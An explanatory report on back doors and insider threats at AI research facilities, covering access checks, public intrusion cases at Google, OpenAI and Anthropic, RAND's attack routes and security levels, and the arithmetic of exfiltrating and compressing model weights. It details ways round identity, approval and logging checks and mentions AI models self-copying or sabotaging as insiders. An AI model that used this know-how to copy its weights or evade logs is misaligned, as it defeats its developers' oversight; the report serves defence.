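# Back doors into AI research facilities: hidden access, insiders and the loss of institutional control

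## What is a back door into an AI research facility?

A back door is an undisclosed way into a system that bypasses the system's normal access checks. It takes away part of an organisation's institutional control, which is the ability to decide, through its own rules, who may copy, change, run or stop the system, and to tell when someone has done so. An AI research facility consists of the computers, software, machines and buildings that an organisation uses to train, test and run AI models. Its most valuable contents are usually the files that hold the model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

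Insiders are better placed than outsiders to build a back door, though outsiders can use one. An insider is any person or AI agent to whom the organisation has granted access, including contractors and suppliers' staff. Counting AI agents as insiders is fairly recent. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses "insider threats" only for employees and contractors and treats misbehaving models as a separate danger, though it notes that a company's internal models often have access to its training infrastructure, weights, security controls and private code. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the paper quotes, counts sabotage or self-copying by a model as an insider threat. The Code's usage seems better for questions of access, since an agent can reach whatever an engineer with the same login can.

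Computer security specialists have never agreed on one definition of a back door. Zdziarski remarked in *Backdoor* (2016) that for decades they had relied on knowing one when they saw it. The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reads "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system", with no mention of motive. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes both an older government definition, which covers hidden mechanisms that bypass security controls, and a 2020 definition from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US policy body, which requires intentional design. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* uses a stricter definition, under which a back door is an intentional construct, known to its builder but not to the user, that compromises the security the user expects.

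These wordings differ mainly over intent. It seems enough to require that somebody made or kept the route as a way in, whether or not they meant harm. The *back door* entry in the Jargon File, an old glossary of programmers' slang, gives the ordinary example of privileged accounts that come with an operating system for the vendor's field technicians.

A route is undisclosed when the people responsible for access to the system under the organisation's own rules do not know about it. Rumour and press reports do not count as disclosure. Zdziarski reasoned this way about the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip with built-in access for law enforcement. Newspapers had covered that access, but the manual for the one telephone device that contained the chip did not mention it, so he classed the device as backdoored.

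### The parts that someone can enter

The weights sit in storage that is physically much like any other cloud storage. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes private network links to that storage, which reduce its exposure to the internet. Next to the storage is the training cluster, a large group of processors that train models, together with the software that assigns them jobs. Training jobs read and write weights as they run, so a hidden way into the cluster may well give access to the weights too.

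Code repositories hold the programs that run everything else, including the access checks, so somebody who can quietly change this code can rewrite the access rules without having to break them. OpenAI therefore requires several people to approve changes to its infrastructure code. It also restricts who can start the automated pipelines that test and install that code, partly because the pipelines can access stored passwords and keys.

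The service that runs finished models for staff and customers needs a working copy of the weights, and whoever controls that service controls which model people are really talking to. Some facilities also have robots, which turn software commands into movement. Operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment, runs the building's cooling, power and doors. An intruder with no account on the cluster could still halt a training run by switching off the cooling. NIST's definition of a back door comes from its guide to operational technology and applies to door controllers as well as servers.

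The boundaries between these parts change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after a security incident involving its own models and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code.

### One request to read a weight file

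Suppose a researcher wants to read a weight file to test a way of compressing it. Four checks apply to her request: identity, permission, approval and log.

She first proves who she is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires a physical security key for this, according to its report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Software then checks whether her role may read the file. Under the rule of least privilege, each account gets only the access its current task needs, so her role should cover this file and little else. At Anthropic she must then give a reason, and a second person must authorise the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically. In 2024 OpenAI described a similar arrangement, in which an internal service sends each request to approvers named in a policy. The general term is multi-party authorisation, which means that the system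 runs a sensitive action only after two or more people approve it. Anthropic presents its version as established good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations. Finally, the system records the access in a central log, which software checks for unusual activity.

The log records what people do but, unlike the other checks, does not stop them. It matters because institutional control includes knowing what has happened, and without a record the organisation would have to rely on what the people involved say.

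| Check | What happens to the researcher's request | A hidden route that avoids the check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | She proves who she is with a security key | A password written into the program, which admits anyone who types it |
| Permission | Software compares her role with the list for that file | An unlisted rule that lets a background account read all storage |
| Approval | A colleague reads her reason and agrees, for a limited time | A direct path to the storage that does not run through the approval software |
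| Log | The system records who read which file, and when | A setting that discards the entries for one account |

A route around an identity check can be very small. Thomas and Francillon give the example of a program that lets a user in if the password is valid *or* if it matches one fixed word in the code. The genuine password check still works for everyone else. Such a route also undermines later checks, because the log may record a visit by an account that belongs to no real person.

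Some accounts hold standing privileges, which are permissions that last without a new request, so the approval behind them may be years old. OpenAI listed a reduction in standing privileges among its changes of August 2026. These privileges are not back doors while the organisation has them on record, but it can easily lose track of them.

### What a back door is not

An accidental flaw is a mistake that nobody intended as an entrance, but in practice it is sometimes impossible to tell from a back door. Thomas and Francillon acknowledge that a bug planted on purpose can be technically identical to an honest one, and they call the doubtful cases "deniable" back doors. The history of the code may settle the matter by showing who inserted a change and when; they cite a failed attempt to plant a back door in the Linux kernel in 2003. An intruder can also use a flaw to create a back door. The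 Code Red II worm, one of Zdziarski's examples, got into web servers through a vulnerability caused by a programming error, then installed a back door for controlling the machine remotely.

A thief who logs in with a stolen password uses the front door, because the identity check runs but wrongly accepts the thief. Anthropic argues for requiring a second approver partly because one compromised account is then less likely to expose the model weights.

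Someone can misuse legitimate access even when every access check gives the correct result. A researcher may be who she claims to be, have a role that covers the file and have a colleague's agreement, but have lied about her reason for wanting it. Searching for back doors will not find her. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as reproduced in its report, classed anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights as a "sophisticated" insider risk, and it put that risk out of scope. This researcher belongs to that class.

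Emergency access looks more like a back door because it does skip checks. It is an override that an organisation keeps for when the approval system itself fails. Unlike a back door, it is documented and logged, but records can be lost or become outdated. OpenAI considered it vital in some cases to allow exceptions to its controls, with other protections to compensate, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished tasks. If everyone who knew about an exception has left and the record is gone, the exception has become a back door, even though the access itself hasn't changed.

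A model backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Unlike a back door into a facility, it sits in the model's weights and gives nobody a way into the building or the network. Somebody might plant one through a back door into the facility, or from outside by poisoning public data on which the organisation later trains.

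### Four test cases

The first example is a forgotten test account. An engineer created it while building the storage system, exempted it from approval so that automated tests could run overnight, and then moved to another project. The security team has no record of it. The account is a back door because the engineer built it as a way in, it skips a check, and the people responsible do not know it exists. It may not meet Zdziarski's test, which also requires that the mechanism subvert its disclosed purpose and that an undisclosed actor control it, because here there may be no such actor. In a similar case, Apple's "file relay", an undisclosed diagnostic service on its mobile devices, bypassed the encryption of backups. Zdziarski left open whether it was a back door or just bad engineering, because Apple's intention was unclear. The wider definition is safer for a facility that holds model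 weights, because anyone who finds the account can bypass approval, whatever its creator intended. If the account were on the register and subject to all four checks, it would not be a back door, though somebody should still delete it.

The clearest case of a back door is an undocumented maintenance login that the supplier's technicians know about and the customer does not. Zdziarski gives nearly the same example, a router with a built-in maintenance password that overrides the administrator's list of users. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real back doors, several of them in routers, and judged that none was deniable, because in each the path from the secret input to the privileged access was explicit in the product. If the supplier writes the login into the contract and the customer puts it through its own checks, it becomes ordinary contractor access.

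A departed engineer's key that still works is not a back door, although it may allow as much damage. The organisation issued the key and the normal checks accept it, but nobody revoked it. Expiring permissions limit this problem. At OpenAI, for example, access to sensitive resources lapses unless someone renews it. If the engineer added a second key to the servers before leaving, outside the staff directory, that key is a back door because nobody ever checked or approved it.

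The executive override known to two people is the hardest of the four cases. Institutional control belongs to the organisation acting through its rules, but a chief executive might claim to be the owner under Zdziarski's definition, which says that a computer's owner is whoever has the authority to control access to it. If the organisation's rules give the security team or the board a say over access, and neither knows about the override, it is a back door, however senior its holders. If the rules make those two people solely responsible for access, the override is not a back door under this report's definition, because they have hidden nothing from anyone entitled to know. The rules are then seriously flawed, because the override could still be used for personal power.

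### Losing control while everything appears to work

Information security traditionally has three aims, confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies them to AI. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the weights and other secrets. An organisation loses it when someone copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Integrity means that nobody has altered the model, its data or its infrastructure without authorisation. An intruder violates it by replacing the approved weights on the serving machines with an altered set. Availability means that systems work when the organisation needs them. Someone with hidden access to the power supply can shut them down.

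Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives already protect availability, because outages cost money, and that integrity gets the least attention relative to its importance. They are probably right about outages, but a hidden *ability* to shut a cluster down costs nothing until somebody uses it, so companies have no commercial pressure to look for it.

Copying a file leaves the original where it was, and the model keeps answering questions as before. Thomas and Francillon explain more generally why a compromised system can seem to work normally. They describe a system as a set of states, with inputs that move it from one state to another, and compare the version that really runs with the version the user expects. A back door gives the real version states or transitions that the expected version lacks. The two can still behave identically on every input except the back door's trigger,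 so ordinary use and testing may never reveal the difference.

An intruder can also falsify what the operators see. Banerjee, in a separate essay, recalls Stuxnet, the malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while reporting normal readings to the staff. A swapped model could similarly go unnoticed if it performed as well as the old one on everyday tasks. He suggests regularly checking the weights in service against a reference hash, a short code computed from the approved file that changes if the file does. He suspects that some developers move too fast to run even the checks they already have the data for. The check also depends on where the organisation keeps the reference hash, because an intruder who can change both the hash and the weights can make them match.

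## What have insiders and intruders done at AI companies?

Five cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are public in enough detail to compare, two involving employees and three involving outsiders. They concern documents, messages, recorded conversations and company accounts, and no one has shown that model weights left the company in any of them. Most of the people involved used a staff login, a messaging channel open to everyone or an accidental flaw in another company's software, and did not need a back door.

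### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer documents

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and could read confidential files about the computers that train its models. According to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of them to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build a facility for training models but did not include a model.

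Press accounts give other totals, probably because they count different things. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages.

While copying the files, Ding was also looking for business in China. From about June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint reports that prosecutors also alleged he had an intern use his Google badge several times while he was in China, to make it seem that he was in the office. If so, the badge records were false even though the reader was working correctly.

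His lawyers argued that a large number of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. One lawyer also told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. If the lawyers were right about how many people could see the documents, Google was not following the principle of least privilege, and such broad access makes it hard to notice one more person reading a file.

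On 20 August, less than seven months after the espionage convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the same ruling. Twelve days later, at sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The first would be worse news for Google, because it would mean that a feeble effort was enough to get more than two thousand pages out.

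Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, more than the zero to six months the sentencing guidelines suggested. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

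When it announced the verdict, the Justice Department did not say how Google found out. Ding still had his job about nineteen months after the first upload, so even if Google's monitoring detected something, it did not stop him in that time.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to the charges against him and is presumed innocent. Most public information about his case comes from prosecutors.

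Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* describes the device as a small circuit board with a microphone, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon.

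Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and it had no camera inside. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it on several dates. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television. RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, which relays the BBC, dates this to 5 October. It adds that guards found a bag elsewhere in the building that day, containing his documents, wallet and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI said it used its own AI product to identify the employee, whom it dismissed and reported to the FBI.

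Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh with his family. The complaint became public on 13 October. It charged him with using a device to intercept spoken communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison.

In a later memorandum, filed in October and summarised in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged Alfozan by WhatsApp to come home and join a Saudi AI project. They also reported finding photographs on his phone of another hidden recorder and of equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. According to a Reuters report on NDTV, a court filing alleges that he used one of OpenAI's internal AI tools to find out which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Such a tool can help an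 employee quickly find an answer in the many documents they have permission to read but might never have opened.

In the most serious allegation, prosecutors wrote in November that they had found more than 160 hours of audio on Alfozan's laptop, in hundreds of files from dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that at least one of the meetings was between OpenAI and a foreign government, and that Alfozan had allegedly photographed the confidential terms of a deal with another company.

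This is hard to reconcile with the October complaint, in which OpenAI said that it had recovered no files from the recorder's memory card and that the recorder had been installed two days before it was found. If the November filing is right about the three weeks of recordings, a recorder was in place earlier, and the device OpenAI found did not show how much somebody had taken.

Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, has stressed that prosecutors charged his client under a recording law and not as a foreign agent, and that the family had booked the flight in advance. The defence portrays Alfozan as an overly curious tinkerer and argues that the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. The claim about Saudi intelligence seems fair on the published evidence, since a future employer's messages don't prove that anyone received a recording. A court refused him bail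 because he might flee, and his lawyers asked again in November. As of December 2026 the charges remained unproven.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement came before the November filing and does not cover conversations, which the recorder was meant to capture. If the allegations are true, the recorder is the closest thing to a planted back door in the five cases. It would have been built as a hidden way around a rule about who could be in the room, although it would not have given its owner control over any model.

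### What everyone at OpenAI could read

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. By that account, every employee could read the stolen details about the company's most advanced model. The Reuters report on NDTV does not identify the intruder or explain how the person got in or how OpenAI noticed.

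Some employees had been worried about this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and shared it with some board members after the breach. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

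Their main complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, a "monorepo", where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. Three of the people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test new models, although employees often modified them.

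OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo excludes the model weights and some of its code. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

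Both accounts could be true. The anonymous critics describe practices that go back several years, while the company mostly describes the present. Neither side disputes that the monorepo contains a great deal of code. In July 2026, outsiders showed that they could reach it.

### Hacktron's route to OpenAI's code

In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI, describe how they took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July. They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another firm's software, Discourse. A flaw in a Discourse component gave them control of the forum, and a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them into the accounts of people who logged in. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal monorepo, so the researchers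 could reach that code as well.

The work took less than 72 hours from first discovery. They used Anthropic models, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) puts their AI spending at under $3,000.

As proof, they opened one harmless pull request, a proposed change that has no effect until somebody accepts it, and then stopped. They chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive. They write that in theory they could also have reached Slack messages and emails through the services that employees connect to ChatGPT and Codex, but they did not test how far they could go.

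The pull request shows that the researchers could propose a change from inside, but not that they could have put it into effect. OpenAI requires several approvals for changes to its infrastructure code. Read access might be enough for a spy, though. Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a monorepo does not isolate projects as separate repositories do, and that a coding agent's access to it can be broad and persistent. Anyone who takes over the employee's account also gets the agent's access.

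OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the intruders. A few hours before they entered the monorepo, they reported the forum flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. After entering it, they also messaged friends at the company. Their timeline gives no sign that OpenAI had noticed by itself, although a company would not necessarily tell bug hunters if it had. OpenAI confirmed a fix about fourteen hours after the first report and later paid $6,500. It said the award was for the flaw on its own side, because its rules excluded testing of the forum. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had thanked the researchers and taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

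Before the fix, anyone who had found the same two flaws could have taken over the account of any employee who logged in to the forum. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup founded by former staff of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, says it hacked Anthropic while taking part in a bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, its researchers failed to break in after a few days of trying, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in under twelve hours. Cathedral told Anthropic in early October 2026, and *The Washington Post* published the story on 26 October after seeing a report by the startup.

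The two companies disagree about what Cathedral reached. Cathedral's report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said nobody reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the categories on Cathedral's list. If the list is accurate, the transcripts are perhaps the most interesting item, because someone who can read them gets much of what a hidden recorder would provide without entering the building.

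Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic also disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had closed the holes, and that it found no sign anyone else had used them. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Each company had a reason to prefer its own version, since Cathedral sells cyber defence to the government its claims were alarming, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

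Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Post* and gave the closest thing to an independent view. He thought they were serious and said Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better.

Infobae aptly observes that an AI laboratory is now in effect two companies. One builds the model under tight security, while the other pays salaries and arranges meetings with the same software as any ordinary business, and intruders come in through the second. Infobae's claim that the defences around the model stopped all three incidents of 2026 is less convincing. Hacktron stopped on purpose, and Alfozan allegedly wanted conversations. Only Cathedral's failed first attempt on Anthropic's own software gives any indication of how strong the inner defences are, and there is no public evidence that Cathedral was looking for weights.

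### The public record on stolen weights

| Case | Documents or messages | Overheard talk | System access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputer software; appeal pending | None alleged | His own staff access | None alleged |
| Unknown outsider, OpenAI, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | None reported | Company-wide Slack channels, according to OpenAI | None reported |
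| Hacktron, OpenAI, July 2026 | None, according to Hacktron | None | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and the monorepo | None; OpenAI says the monorepo holds no weights |
| Alfozan, OpenAI, September 2026 (all alleged) | Photograph of a confidential document | More than 160 hours of recordings | Searches with a staff AI tool | OpenAI saw no sign of it |
| Cathedral, Anthropic, October 2026 | Slack messages, salaries and job offers, according to Cathedral | Transcripts of meetings, according to Cathedral | Sales, human resources and IT systems | None, according to Anthropic |

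The table leaves out episodes that were not mainly about taking information, such as the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, found no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the three later cases in the table is a documented theft of weights either. This rests largely on the companies' own statements, which have some support. Cathedral had a commercial reason to report the most alarming thing it found, and the finds that the press attributes to it do not include weights.

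A company's report that it found no sign of theft is only as reliable as its logs. The company could report the same thing if someone had stolen files through a hidden route that bypasses the logs, or if nobody had looked for a theft. A theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place.

A theft enters the public record only if somebody detects it and discloses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies detect half of all weight thefts and that one in five detected thefts becomes public. Each theft then has a one in ten chance of appearing in the record. After six independent thefts, the chance that the record is still empty is 0.9 to the power of six, or about 53%. The real rates are unknown, and they surely depend on the thief. Someone who posted stolen weights online would be easy to notice, but a government that ran the model quietly on its own computers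 might never be noticed.

In the known cases, disclosure depended heavily on the people involved. Hacktron and Cathedral both reported themselves, which a spy would not do. The public still waited seven weeks to hear about the first and about three weeks for the second. Some delay is reasonable, because a company should close a hole before describing it. But a company has little commercial reason to announce a breach that no customer, court or newspaper will reveal, and Reuters notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning very large share offerings. Prosecutors disclosed most of the details about Ding and Alfozan, which they can do only when a suspect is within reach.

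Counting cases can also mislead in the other direction. Two of the five intrusions were by security firms that wanted attention, so they are better evidence of how easily someone could get in than of how often enemies do. Three of the five happened between July and October 2026. That might reflect a real increase, since both firms used AI to find their way in quickly, but it might equally reflect more people looking. Five cases are too few to tell which.

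## How could hidden access be used to copy model weights?

A company controls a model only while every copy of the weights is on machines it runs. Anyone who copies the weights elsewhere can retrain the model, or run it without answer filters, logging or the risk of losing an account. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer adds before release.

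Deleting or changing the original weights does not affect a copy, so the developer cannot recall it. Nobody has publicly documented a theft of weights from a company's own systems. However, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counts one or perhaps two cases in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. A developer can hide marks in the weights that show where a copy came from. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found such marks cheap and reasonably robust. The marks might help identify a leak, but they do not stop anyone from running the model.

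### What a thief still needs

Running a model costs far less than creating one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief would need hardware to run the stolen model, and would also need its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. An expert might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

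The hardware needed to run a copied model is an obstacle for an individual. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, so running it requires at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each and someone who can make them work together. A government or a well-funded company could manage that easily. A disgruntled engineer might not be able to, but could still sell the weights or post them online.

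To steal model weights, a thief has to reach a place that holds them in readable form, read them without being stopped, and move about a terabyte of data out of the building. A back door helps most with the first two steps because it bypasses checks on identity, permission and approval. The thief still has to move the same amount of data, so some of the most important defences are meant to stop it from leaving.

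### RAND's list of routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting closer to the weights) in nine categories. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. The vast majority of the 38 have been used in real cases.

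Four of the categories are ordinary computer intrusion. Attackers run their own code through software flaws, take over existing logins, undermine the access-control system, or bypass it. Deliberate back doors in security products and protocols count as undermining the system. Bypassing it includes using less secure copies of the data or weaker alternative logins, so using a forgotten test account that skips approval would count.

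Another category of attack, specific to AI, includes flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that trick a system into executing code, and two methods that do not require the weight file. An attacker can calculate weights from the model's answers (model extraction) or train an imitation on those answers (distillation). Both methods are weaker than theft so far. According to Brown and colleagues, published work has extracted a model's exact final layer, and imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original.

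The other four categories extend beyond ordinary hacking:

- **Unusual access to data or networks** includes wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment, and ways into networks with no outside connection.
- **Physical access** ranges from a small device left in an office to an armed break-in or a military takeover.
- **Supply chain attacks** go through equipment, code or vendors that the organisation relies on.
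- **Human intelligence** covers bribery, extortion and the placement of trained candidates in jobs. It also covers access that an organisation's own leaders have approved.

Only a few of the 38 vectors are themselves back doors. Many of the others are ways to install a back door or use one that somebody else left. Defending well against one category does not make up for a gap in another, because each can be a separate path to the weights.

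RAND also asked the experts how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged that eight vectors were likely to be infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and much less about physical intrusion, suppliers and spies, though they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND thinks its scores for states may well be too low, partly because national security experts told it that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

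### The five security levels

RAND matched a security level to each class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 should also meet the requirements for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
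| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, multi-party authorisation, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

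RAND defines SL5, the top security level, more cautiously than the other four. It says a system at the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas someone "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of them. Insiders first appear in the definitions at SL3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND offers the measures as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

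Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name to SL3 but belongs to a different scale. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, so meeting that standard does not mean a developer has reached SL3.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

The simplest defence is to keep the weights in few places. Each copy needs its own guards and logs, and a company cannot protect a copy it has forgotten. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. Central storage makes such copies easier to notice, but someone with hidden access to the central store could still copy the weights. The servers that run the model also need a working copy, so the company always has more than one place to defend.

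The company can also stop people from reading the file directly. Most researchers need to use the weights to run the model or train it further, for example, and a narrow program can do this for them without revealing the weights themselves. At SL3, RAND recommends that authorised users work only through such an interface, and that it contain as little code as possible. At SL4, the external interfaces run on specialised hardware.

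This should stop a curious employee or an intruder who has stolen that employee's login, but it will not stop someone using a back door in the interface's own code or an administrator who can bypass the interface. A very narrow interface could also make some research impractical, such as mechanistic interpretability, which needs closer access to study a model's internal workings.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it would ease the disagreement, because those people would pose much less risk.

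### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works even against a thief who has already got past the access checks. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The defence relies on weights being large and a model's normal answers being small.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, makes a file of 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would move the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

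Compression shortens the copying time considerably. A company that serves a model has to keep it fast, which limits how far it can shrink the weights. A thief can accept a copy degraded by heavier compression and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues report that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 this way. Those factors are relative to weights stored at two bytes per parameter, so the range for a model stored at one byte per parameter is about 8 to 50.

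A shorter transfer also gives the defenders less time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the thief's chance of finishing a *T*-day transfer is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The last column below uses an invented detection rate of 1% a day.

| Copy of the model | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit a second |
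|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 13 minutes | 93 days | 39% |
| Compressed 8 times | 100 seconds | 12 days | 89% |
| Compressed 50 times | 16 seconds | 2 days | 98% |

The evidence is better for the middle row than for the last one. Brown and colleagues shrank a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16 times and lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard test. Their case for the most extreme ratios depends partly on a 70-billion-parameter model. For that model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the repaired model performed. Larger models seemed easier to compress. A company setting a limit today should probably assume compression by at least a factor of 8.

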